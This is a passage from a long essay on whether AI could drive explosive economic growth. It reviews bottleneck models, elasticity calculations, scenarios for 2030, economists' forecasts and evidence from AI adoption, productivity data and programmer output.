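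The method measures how surprised someone who knew only the growth figures should be. It can't show how much growth a particular cause could produce. Yearly swings in medieval Britain's growth came largely from harvests, epidemics and wars, none of which affects how fast robots could build robots. The method also treats the same acceleration as more surprising in an economy with steadier growth, even though steadier growth doesn't make a new technology less powerful. Clancy's calculation still greatly weakens the claim that the Industrial Revolution is a precedent for 20 or 30% growth. Forecasts that high have to be based on the loop between output and AI workers, and on evidence that the loop would work.

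### When land stopped holding Britain back

Land rents offer some evidence about what caused Britain's acceleration. The economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) fitted a growth model to centuries of British data. After 1750, population, wages and capital all grew quickly, which should have made land scarcer and pushed up rents, but rents stayed almost flat. So land must have become less important, and much of the growth came from that change. The forum post *Explosive growth from substitution*, which draws on their paper, credits steam power, because coal could replace energy that people had got from plants and animals raised on the land.

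The invention of farming raised productivity by a similar amount, according to the post, but land remained as important as before. Labour now limits growth roughly as land once did, because nobody can increase the number of workers quickly. If AI could replace workers as coal replaced land, output could grow without waiting for the population to grow.

This explanation can be checked in a way that a curve through ancient population estimates can't. If the economy were losing its need for labour, the share of income going to workers should fall, but it has not fallen much so far in the 2020s. People also use labour for many more purposes than they ever used land, so it may be harder to replace. The post suggests looking at AI's own supply chain, including chip design, data-centre construction and power generation. If labour made up a small and shrinking share of costs there, AI would be getting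 close to expanding without more people. The post's author knows of no serious attempt to measure that share.

### "This Can't Go On"

Growth of 2% can't last forever either. In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Karnofsky calculated that another 8,200 years of it would multiply the economy by 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70. Our galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, and nobody could travel beyond it in that time, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky concluded that steady growth must give way to stagnation (growth slows or ends), explosion (growth accelerates until it reaches its limits) or collapse (a disaster destroys much of the economy).

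Some readers objected that creativity could keep making life better without using more material, and Karnofsky tried to answer them in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. Another reply, *This Can Go On, Pt. 1*, proposes a "simmer", in which the economy grows 0.2 to 0.5% a year for the 25,000 years that humanity might be confined to the Milky Way. At 0.2%, the economy would double about every 350 years, which most people alive today would probably call stagnation.

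The atom calculation sets a limit thousands of years away, so it can't show that growth will change in this century. Explosive growth would also be temporary, because it must end in stagnation or collapse when it reaches its limits. When Roodman's model included natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated boom exhausted them and output crashed.

Stagnation most directly contradicts the claim that only collapse can keep the change smaller than the twentieth century's. Davidson gave at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy would be doubling only about every 50 years, or growing by 1.4% a year. At that rate, output would rise fourfold in a century, compared with sixteenfold in the twentieth. The theory that predicts explosive growth if AI can replace researchers also predicts slower growth if it can't, because falling birth rates would eventually leave fewer people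 to come up with ideas.

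## Whether work that stays human would hold growth down

Even if AI could do most work, the work left to people might keep growth slow. The Stanford economist Charles Jones points out, in an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), that an ordinary desktop computer is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. The productivity of the people using these computers has risen far less, and American growth stayed at about 2% a year.

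Economists call work that stays scarce a bottleneck or a weak link. Suppose design makes up a tenth of the cost of a house. If AI designs houses for free, each house costs a tenth less, but extra designs won't lead to more houses without more builders. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, several years before the current boom. They also found that growth could explode if AI took over all the work of making goods and finding new ideas.

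### A worked example

The strength of a bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution, *s*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When *s* is zero, tasks must be combined in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Between zero and 1, extra work on one task helps a little, but no amount of it can replace a missing task. At 1 or above, an unlimited supply of one task would make total output unlimited.

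Imagine an economy in which people do all the work and every task matters equally. AI then does a share *b* of the tasks for free, and the people who did them move to the remaining tasks. Output becomes this many times as large:

(1 / (1 − *b*))^(1 / (1 − *s*))

If half of all tasks become free and *s* is 0.5, output rises fourfold. Each remaining task gets twice as many workers, which doubles output. Output doubles again because the free tasks are so plentiful that each unit of output needs only half as much of the remaining work.

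If workers can't move, the economy gets only the second doubling, and the exponent falls to *s* / (1 − *s*).

| Elasticity, *s* | Output if half of tasks are free, workers move | Free tasks needed for a sevenfold rise | Output if half are free, workers can't move | Free tasks needed for a sevenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 2 times | 86% | no gain | impossible |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 75% | 1.3 times | 99% |
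| 0.5 | 4 times | 63% | 2 times | 86% |
| 0.75 | 16 times | 39% | 8 times | 48% |

The rough estimate that machines would have to take over six sevenths of all work corresponds to the top row of the table, where plentiful work can't make up for scarce work at all. If it can even partly make up for scarce work, machines need to take over less, provided that workers can move.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, applied the version without movement to the American economy. About two thirds of GDP goes to workers, and they supposed that half of that pays for cognitive tasks. If AI did all those tasks with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5. If software, which accounts for about 2% of GDP, became free, GDP would rise by 2% or less. If the displaced office workers joined the people in the remaining jobs,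 with no extra machines, the gain from AI doing the cognitive tasks would rise to about 48% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.5.

The worked example leaves out a lot. AI needs chips and electricity, so its work is never quite free, and an accountant can't become an electrician overnight. Both would make the gain smaller. But the gain could be larger if companies gave the remaining workers better tools, or if AI sped up research or made new products possible. The formula also gives only the final size of the economy, not how long the change takes.

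### How hard one kind of work is to replace with another

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity between tasks of 0.3. Studies of how easily machines replace workers mostly find elasticities between 0.3 and 0.7. Those estimates should be at least as high as the elasticity between tasks, because they also include companies handing whole tasks over to machines. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, but note that estimates based on occupations range from below 1 to above 1.

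Spending on computers also suggests that computing is a poor replacement for other inputs. The share of American business income that pays for computing equipment rose to about 4.3% around 2000, then fell to 3.0%, although businesses used far more computing power. The price of computing fell faster than its use grew, as we would expect if businesses can't easily substitute a cheaper input for the others.

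All this evidence comes from economies in which people still did much of the work. Nobody has measured how easily one task makes up for another when machines do most of them. In the table, raising this value from 0.3 to 0.75 roughly halves the share of work that AI must take over.

### The pace of automation

Bottlenecks limit how much each newly automated task adds, but growth also depends on how quickly machines take over new tasks. In the worked example with workers moving, the growth rate is

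*x* / (1 − *s*)

where *x* is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. At an elasticity of 0.5, growth is twice *x*. A sevenfold rise over a century takes about 1% of the remaining tasks a year. The same rise in a decade takes between 9 and 10% a year.

Jones and Tonetti estimated the historical pace of automation by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in several industries and judge how far machines had taken over each at different dates, a measurement they call "heroic". Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks a year in American business as a whole, and 4% in the computer industry. Their main estimate is that if machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, American business would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the same tasks would have added little, because the other tasks would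 have held output back.

They then simulated the future at both speeds, with automation also speeding up research. If AI continues the pattern of American business as a whole, growth in income per person reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. If every industry automates like the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income reaches seven times its 2020 level in the mid-2040s.

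One version of each simulation assumes that some tasks can never be automated. If 3% of tasks stay human, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. But at the historical pace of automation, this limit makes no visible difference for 75 years, so growth stays slow in this century because machines take over tasks slowly, not because a few tasks stay human forever.

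Critics mostly dispute the assumed speed of automation. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040, somewhat higher than in the March version of the paper, and predicts that earlier automation will raise it to at least 30%. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. The simulations suggest that the disagreement is also about timing, since the same bottlenecks can allow either 2.5% or double-digit growth.

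### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* adds most of what the worked example leaves out, at least for the next few years. Korinek and colleagues divide each task into separate pieces of work, such as reviewing one contract. AI can do a piece alone or help a worker do it faster. In these scenarios, AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office work), which employ 62% of American workers. Displaced workers have to look for other jobs, often in occupations new to them, and the cost of capital rises as companies need more of it.

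The scenarios start from the same estimates for mid-2026 and then diverge. At that point, AI was doing or helping with about 1.4% of the economy's human tasks.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tasks AI could affect | none | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Human tasks actually done with AI | none | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
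| Workers' share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Years for a sevenfold rise at this growth rate | 100 | 84 | 38 | 14 |

The last row extrapolates these growth rates, though Korinek and colleagues do not claim that any of them would last. The rates are also for total GDP, while the yardstick is income per person. Subtracting the model's 0.33% yearly labour force growth raises the modest figure from 84 years to about 97, but adds only about two years to the substantial figure and almost nothing to the extreme one. The modest scenario would therefore roughly repeat the twentieth century's growth. The substantial scenario would be more than twice as fast, though still far from explosive.

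Bottlenecks reduce the gain even in the extreme scenario. In the worked example, output would double if AI did 30% of tasks for free, at the same elasticity of 0.5. Korinek and colleagues get a gain of 32%, because AI makes the affected work only about 2.2 times as productive, new equipment is expensive, and many displaced workers are still looking for jobs. Labour also makes up only 60% of costs. The gain would be 43% if companies could add capital without raising its cost, and 21% if adding capital were much harder than Korinek and colleagues assume.

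Wages in the extreme scenario show that the bottleneck is work outside cognitive occupations. Pay in cognitive occupations falls 11.5% below what it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations rises 34% above it. Electricians and care workers, for example, earn more because AI produces plenty of the cognitive work that complements theirs. Total labour income barely changes, so almost all of the economy's gain goes to owners of capital.

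Growth of 15% would be hard to sustain on this path. The burst comes from AI quickly taking over cognitive work, and the amount of that work is limited. Once AI did nearly all of it, further rapid growth would need robots, much faster research or continued large gains on tasks that AI already does. The model largely leaves out robots and faster research.

Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which accompanies the paper, acknowledges that the model also leaves out weak demand, financial disruption and catastrophes. A slump or disaster could make growth lower than in the scenarios. Some economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was more of a thought experiment. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

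### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that AI's abilities are already growing explosively, but in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* they call economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5% a much more reasonable baseline, though they say this is not a forecast.

They suggest thinking first about how much richer people will be, and then about the growth rate. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7% a year. One that becomes ten times as large in 15 years, and a hundred times as large in 30, grows by 16.6% a year.

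Moll and Imas agree that ordinary growth theory allows an explosion once machines can replace workers. They argue that double-digit growth in practice would require five assumptions to hold together:

- AI automates work quickly throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI automates, instead of on messy jobs, personal relationships or goods that need scarce materials.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and companies invest to produce it.
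- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
- AI automates research, so technology advances explosively.

The assumption about spending is the bottleneck argument seen from the buyer's side. An industry that accounts for 10% of spending adds about ten percentage points to growth if it doubles its output in a year. If its prices then fall so far that its share drops to 1%, another doubling adds only one point. Computing has already lost part of its share of income in this way.

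Demand could also fall short if displaced workers had less to spend. But in the industrial explosion that Binder describes, companies rather than households buy most of the output, as machines for making more machines. That depends on whether they expect anyone to buy the final products.

Weak links are also a reason for the concern about cyber incidents. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links slow AI's benefits but may speed up its risks, because breaking one link can damage the whole chain. For example, an attacker could do great harm by using AI that writes software better than any person to hack the financial system.

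The assumption about research seems stronger than double-digit growth requires. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, fast automation is enough for a burst of growth above 15%, with hardly any help from faster research. Research matters much more if the growth is to last, though the bottlenecks that Tadepalli described could slow it too.

Moll and Imas have bet that US growth in real GDP per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The extreme scenario would put growth at roughly that threshold. The bet is a good test of the boldest forecasts but a much weaker test of their own baseline, because they would win whether growth was 4% or 12%.

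Moll and Imas's baseline growth of 4 to 5% a year per person would, if it lasted, raise incomes sevenfold in 41 to 50 years. They argue against an imminent explosion in growth but make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so their essay doesn't rule out a change larger than the twentieth century's.

### The case for explosive growth, and how it has changed

Davidson's 2021 review set out much of the opposing case before today's models existed, as did *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), which gives a longer list of arguments.

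Erdil and Besiroglu gave three reasons to expect explosive growth. AI workers could restore the old loop in which more output leads to more workers and more ideas. The number of AI workers could also grow very quickly, even without new ideas. And a large one-time gain from automation would produce very fast growth if it came within a few years.

In a model where people can build every input, including workers, growth accelerates even if doubling all the machines and AI workers raises output by only about 60%, because new ideas also raise output. This partly answers the objection that explosive growth depends on an assumption that must hold almost exactly. The returns to machines can be well below the level required in a simpler model that leaves out research.

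They estimated that enough hardware for an AI worker to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, an economy that invested more than a fifth of its income could grow by over 30% a year with no improvement in technology. The calculation assumes that software is as capable as the brain and that machines and chips wear out at a negligible rate. It shows that computing costs need not prevent explosive growth, but it doesn't test whether work that stays human would, because it assumes AI can do all human work.

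Erdil and Besiroglu then considered nine objections:

- regulation
- inputs that nobody can increase
- slow automation
- the difficulty of making AI do what people want
- research that proves harder than expected
- statistics that miss the gains
- a preference for human-made goods
- the lack of acceleration after earlier technologies
- physical limits

They thought most of the objections were unlikely to be decisive, often because critics had shown that a limit existed without calculating how much growth it allowed. They thought regulation could prevent explosive growth, but that this would generally require lasting global agreement. They gave about even odds to widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century.

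Newer models include more of the bottlenecks. Cunningham (2025) reports in *Forecasts of AI growth extended* that Korinek and Suh found growth of about 18% a year if AI took over all work within 20 years, with wages falling by about 85%. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating between 50 and 70% of them. Epoch's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, so its figures already allow for bottlenecks.

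Epoch's result is closer to that of Korinek and colleagues than their conclusions suggest. In both models, growth reaches double digits if AI reaches about 30% of tasks within a few years. The extreme scenario requires AI to take over more than 8% of the remaining human tasks each year without a worker's help. That is at least twice the pace Jones and Tonetti estimated for the computer industry, and nearly five times the pace for American business as a whole. In 2026, Davidson and three co-authors reached a similar conclusion about research, according to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026). In their model, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

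### How much work would have to stay human

The economist Pascual Restrepo defines a bottleneck more strictly, as a task whose supply or value must grow without limit for output to grow without limit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a model by Restrepo in which machines eventually take over every such task. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks. If machines can never do one of them, people keep working however much computing power there is.

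A sevenfold rise in output is much easier to reach than growth without limit. In the worked example, people would have to keep more than 37% of all tasks to prevent it at an elasticity of 0.5, or more than 25% at 0.3. About 38% of American workers are outside the cognitive occupations. If online AI did all cognitive work for free, robots did nothing, and everyone displaced moved to the remaining jobs, output would rise about sevenfold at 0.5 and fourfold at 0.3. These estimates overstate what online AI could do, because they count nurses and teachers as cognitive workers although much of their work is physical. So without capable robots, the work left to people could plausibly keep the total change smaller than the twentieth century's, even if there were no collapse.

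With capable robots, the remaining limit would be work that people want other people to do. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks likely to stay human for decades include comforting a dementia patient through a confused night, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Sport and negotiation are too small a part of the economy to keep output from rising sevenfold. Care and teaching are much larger, but the work left to humans there would come close to a quarter of all tasks only if people refused machines for most of it, including the paperwork and cleaning.

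## What the spread of AI so far shows

How fast machines take over work depends on both what AI can do and how quickly people and companies adopt it. In the four years since ChatGPT was released, people have adopted AI faster than they adopted computers or the internet, but the effect on output is still so small that economists disagree about whether there is one.

### What counts as adoption

People who claim AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology often compare unlike things. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) collects most of the figures below.

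| Technology | What the figure measures | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at home | Households with a connection | Farms more than 30 years behind cities |
| Electricity in factories | Share of power from electricity instead of steam | Began in the 1890s, ahead of steam around 1920 |
| Cars | Cars built in the US each year | 4,000 in 1900, 1.9 million in 1920 |
| Personal computers | American homes that own one | About 20 years from 1981 to reach most homes |
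| Internet | People who use it | About five years to reach the level AI reached in two |
| AI | American employees who use it at work | 20% in 2023, 40% in 2025 |

A family had to spend a lot of money to be counted as owning a car or a computer, but anyone with a phone can try a chatbot for free, because AI spreads over networks and devices that took decades to build. Counts of employees who use AI include both those who occasionally ask a chatbot a question and those who give it half their work. Counts of ChatGPT's users, who number in the hundreds of millions, also combine light and heavy users.

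Figures for companies vary even more. About 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026). In another survey that November, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for work. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* puts the share of businesses using AI at 69%, based on a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries.

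The Census Bureau asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its headline figure counts every firm equally, regardless of size. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) reports that larger firms generally use AI more, so a survey with more large firms would give a higher figure. Firms' answers may also miss employees' use of chatbots their employer didn't buy.

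None of these figures counts firms that have reorganised their work around AI. Executives' answers in *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) suggest that use is widespread but shallow, and that measured productivity gains are smaller than those executives perceive. However, Appel and colleagues found that the share of conversations in which people gave Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, a whole task rose from 27% to 39% between late 2024 and August 2025. They also suggest that complex uses may require some companies to modernise their data first, which is expensive.

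AI use varies widely between countries. Appel and colleagues compared each country's share of Claude use with its share of the working-age population. Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the population, India's 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Use rose strongly with national income, though one company's chatbot is an imperfect guide to AI in general. If the productivity gains follow the same pattern, AI could widen the income gap between countries.

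Revenue is better evidence than user numbers that customers find AI useful, because they have to keep paying for it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Board, reports that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But most firms still use AI lightly or not at all, so a minority of heavy users could account for much of the revenue.

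### How factories switched to electricity

Thomas Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. At that time, a steam engine in a typical factory turned long iron shafts, and belts carried the motion to each machine. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them. The shafts kept turning even when only a few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole floor.

Factories that replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor kept this layout. With a small motor on each machine, owners could arrange machines in the order the work required, build lighter single-storey factories, and switch off whatever they weren't using.

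American factories began switching to electric power in the 1890s and finished only in the 1940s, according to testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2026). The economic historian Paul David called the change "a long-delayed and far from automatic business" in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The big rise in factory productivity came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. The delay was partly because the old factories still worked, so owners had little reason to tear them down, and partly because engineers and architects had to learn how to design the new ones.

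AI might spread through companies faster than electricity did, because changing a procedure costs less than changing a building. But faster adoption would not necessarily make the final gain larger. The economist Chad Syverson (Economic Innovation Group, 2026) estimates that technologies such as electricity and computers raised yearly productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Compounded, that makes output per hour about 10 to 35% higher than it would otherwise have been. If AI were only a faster version of electrification, a gain of that size would arrive sooner but still fall far short of a sevenfold rise.

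In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which raise growth only until everyone has them, from general-purpose technologies like the electric dynamo, which lead to many further inventions. If AI is more like the light bulb, fast adoption would mean a short burst of growth.

### The dispute over American productivity

Labour productivity, or output per hour worked, rose at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The bureau had first estimated 3.6%, and a revision that large shows why longer periods are a better guide than a single quarter.

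| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to 2026 | 2.2% |
| 1995 to 2004 | nearly 3.0% |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% |
| Latest four quarters | 2.4% |

After a weak decade, productivity growth has recovered to about its average since 1947. At 2.3% a year, output per hour would take about 86 years to rise sevenfold, not much less than the century it would take at 2%.

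According to Ma (2026), Brynjolfsson argued in February 2026 that AI was starting to raise productivity, citing productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025. Syverson is more cautious, because the acceleration began in mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small and ChatGPT had not come out. Americans had also begun changing jobs and starting businesses more often during the pandemic. Carollo and colleagues likewise attribute most of the acceleration to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* adds that output per hour can rise without any new technology when companies cut surplus hours after a downturn.

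If AI were responsible for the acceleration in productivity, the acceleration should have been greatest in the industries that use AI most. Syverson found a weak link between the two, which could easily be due to chance. The link is more than twice as strong without retail, where productivity accelerated sharply despite little use of AI, but there is no good reason to leave retail out. Soto and colleagues found somewhat faster growth in the industries most exposed to AI, but little change in the trends over time.

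American manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3% a year since the end of 2019 and fell slightly over the latest four quarters. Productivity is rising elsewhere, but robots have not yet had a visible effect on the country's factories as a whole.

Slow growth could also hide progress, an effect economists call the productivity J-curve. When a company pays employees to redesign its work around AI, statisticians usually record only the cost, whereas they would count a new office as output. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first, then too high once the redesign starts to raise output. Syverson and two co-authors found that the low phase can last well beyond a decade with other technologies.

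The J-curve is a good reason not to dismiss AI because of a few disappointing years. But it also makes the optimistic case hard to disprove, since the J-curve is compatible with both slow and fast growth. According to the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, as reported by Fortune (2026), a lasting boom is usually obvious only in hindsight.

Brynjolfsson and the economist Robert Gordon have a public bet about productivity growth this decade (Marketplace, 2025). Brynjolfsson wins if growth averages more than 1.8% a year. It has averaged 2.3% so far, so he needs only about 0.8% a year until the end of 2029. A win would show that Gordon was too pessimistic, but growth of 1.8% is below the average since 1947, so it would not be evidence of a change larger than the twentieth century's.

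### What happened to programmers

Programmers adopted AI early, and their software records most steps of their work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang used these records in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) to study more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

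| Output with all the AI tools studied | Multiple of output without them |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

AI tools that complete a programmer's lines of code raised the number of commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. Releases rose by only 30%, because people still had to review and combine the code and decide what to publish. This pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for tasks across the economy.

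Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps rose across four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not. Either many of the extra apps were poor or people hadn't found them. The study leaves out most software that companies write for their own use, and it has only indirect evidence on quality. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, so the matching may not remove every difference between the developers being compared. Still, this is some of the best direct evidence that a huge increase in one kind of work can produce only a small increase in finished products.

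A study of a single company shows how the bottleneck can move. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they completed each month.

The company came close to its target in the tenth month. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they first used AI and kept rising with practice. With strict controls for anything that affected all developers in the same month, the estimated gain from AI was about 50%, so other causes may have contributed to the full doubling. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The share of code changes that developers later had to undo did not rise.

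The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The checking burden Frey warns about did appear, but the company passed much of it to AI.

The gains were largest in code projects started since 2022 and barely visible in older ones, much as electricity helped new factories more than old ones. But the company achieved in ten months what took factory owners decades. Its circumstances were unusually favourable, with unlimited access to AI tools and managers keen to use them. Doubling the number of pull requests is also easier than doubling the value of the software, especially when everyone knows that managers are counting pull requests.

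### Young workers in exposed jobs

The clearest sign that AI may be affecting employment is among people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a 15% gap in July 2025.

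Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people have AI do tasks for them, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Total employment at the companies in the sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no general loss of jobs.

Critics blamed the gap on higher interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies, remote work and the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they excluded technology companies and programmers, or adjusted for interest rates and remote work. It also kept growing long after interest rates had peaked.

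Other doubts remain. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before generative AI. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which includes only companies present throughout the period and has too many large ones. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar fall among young workers, but no link to whether their employers had adopted AI.

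Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. AI probably caused some of it, because interest rates alone don't easily explain the pattern of ages and tasks. If so, companies began changing whom they hire within four years of ChatGPT's release, much faster than factories adapted to electricity. But the change still affects only a small part of the workforce.

### What economists expected

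The Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026. The median overall forecast in every group was 2.5% growth a year. The researchers also asked about growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can do nearly all housework and factory work faster than people.

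Economists gave rapid AI progress a 14% chance on average. Even in that case, their median forecast was for growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050, with an 80% range from 1% to 7%. They pointed to the long delays with earlier technologies, the work that still needs people, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres. An ageing population and conflicts between countries could also slow growth.

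Growth of 3.5% would raise total output sevenfold in 57 years, compared with 79 years at 2.5%. Income per person would take somewhat longer to rise that much if the population grew. If the growth that the economists forecast for rapid AI progress lasts, change would therefore be faster than in the twentieth century, but far slower than a century of growth in a decade.

The survey ended too early to include much of 2026. Since then, AI appears to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues mention this as an example of AI speeding up research. The respondents also had not seen the gap in young people's employment widen to 19%, the strong third-quarter productivity figure, the July statement "We Must Act Now", or how quickly humanoid shipments would grow.

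This news might raise economists' estimate of the chance of rapid progress, but it would not necessarily raise their growth forecasts much. Experts disagreed mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. If we treat the median forecasts as averages, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 50% would lift expected growth only from 2.5% to about 2.9%. To expect much faster growth, economists would also have to change their minds about bottlenecks and delays.

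### Readings that would favour each view

Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in exposed industries, whether investment in AI leads to productivity gains, and whether employment keeps changing among exposed workers. The table adds other measures with rough thresholds.

| Measure | Late 2026 | Would favour slow change | Would favour much faster change |
|---|---|---|---|
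| Growth in US output per hour, averaged over several years | 2.3% a year | Stays below 3% | Passes 4% and keeps rising |
| Productivity in industries that use AI most | No clear acceleration | Grows at its old pace | Pulls further ahead each year |
| Software releases | Up 30% with AI | Stay far behind code | Catch up, and people use the new software |
| Jobs exposed to AI | Gap among young workers only | Gap stops growing | Gap spreads to experienced workers while output rises quickly |
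| Growth in factory output per hour | 0.3% a year | Stays near the long-run 2% or below | Reaches several times that rate |
| Workers' share of business output | 52.7% | Changes slowly | Falls quickly |

Workers' share of output is the lowest since records began in 1947, but it was declining well before generative AI. Job losses alone would also be weak evidence of a large change, because companies can replace workers without producing much more.

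Productivity growth of 3% would only match the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, which faded. Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 range from 2.4% to more than 15% GDP growth, so a few years will be enough to rule out the fastest of them. Several more years of ordinary growth would be strong evidence against a century's worth of change in the 2030s, but much weaker evidence against such change beginning later, once AI can do most research and robots can do most physical work.

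## Whether daily life and politics would change as much as output

If American incomes rose sevenfold again, daily life might still change less than it did the first time. Robert Gordon, the economist who bet against Brynjolfsson on productivity, makes the best-known argument for this in his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*.

### Changes that could happen only once

In *The end of economic growth*, a book extract, Gordon (2016) calls the years from 1870 to 1970 a "special century" for the United States. In 1870 working-class families carried water in from outside, warmed it over an open hearth and washed in a tub in the kitchen. Some people bathed once a month. No American home had electric wiring in 1880. By 1940 nearly every city home did, 94% had water and sewer pipes, and more than 80% had an indoor flush toilet. Life expectancy at birth rose from 45 to 72 over the special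 century.

Gordon argues that such changes can't be repeated. Once a family has running water, nobody has to carry it again, and better taps add little. A Bureau of Labor Statistics account of the book gives the example of cars, which went from nonexistent to nearly universal and could then improve only in small steps. The gains from preventing child deaths are also limited. Global child mortality was about 4.5% in 2015, so eliminating it would add only about three years to life expectancy.

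Gordon thinks progress since 1970 has mostly been confined to entertainment, communications and information technology, which together made up about 7% of American GDP in 2014. The microwave oven was the only new kitchen appliance that mattered much. In talks, Gordon has shown audiences pictures of a smartphone and a toilet and asked which they would rather give up.

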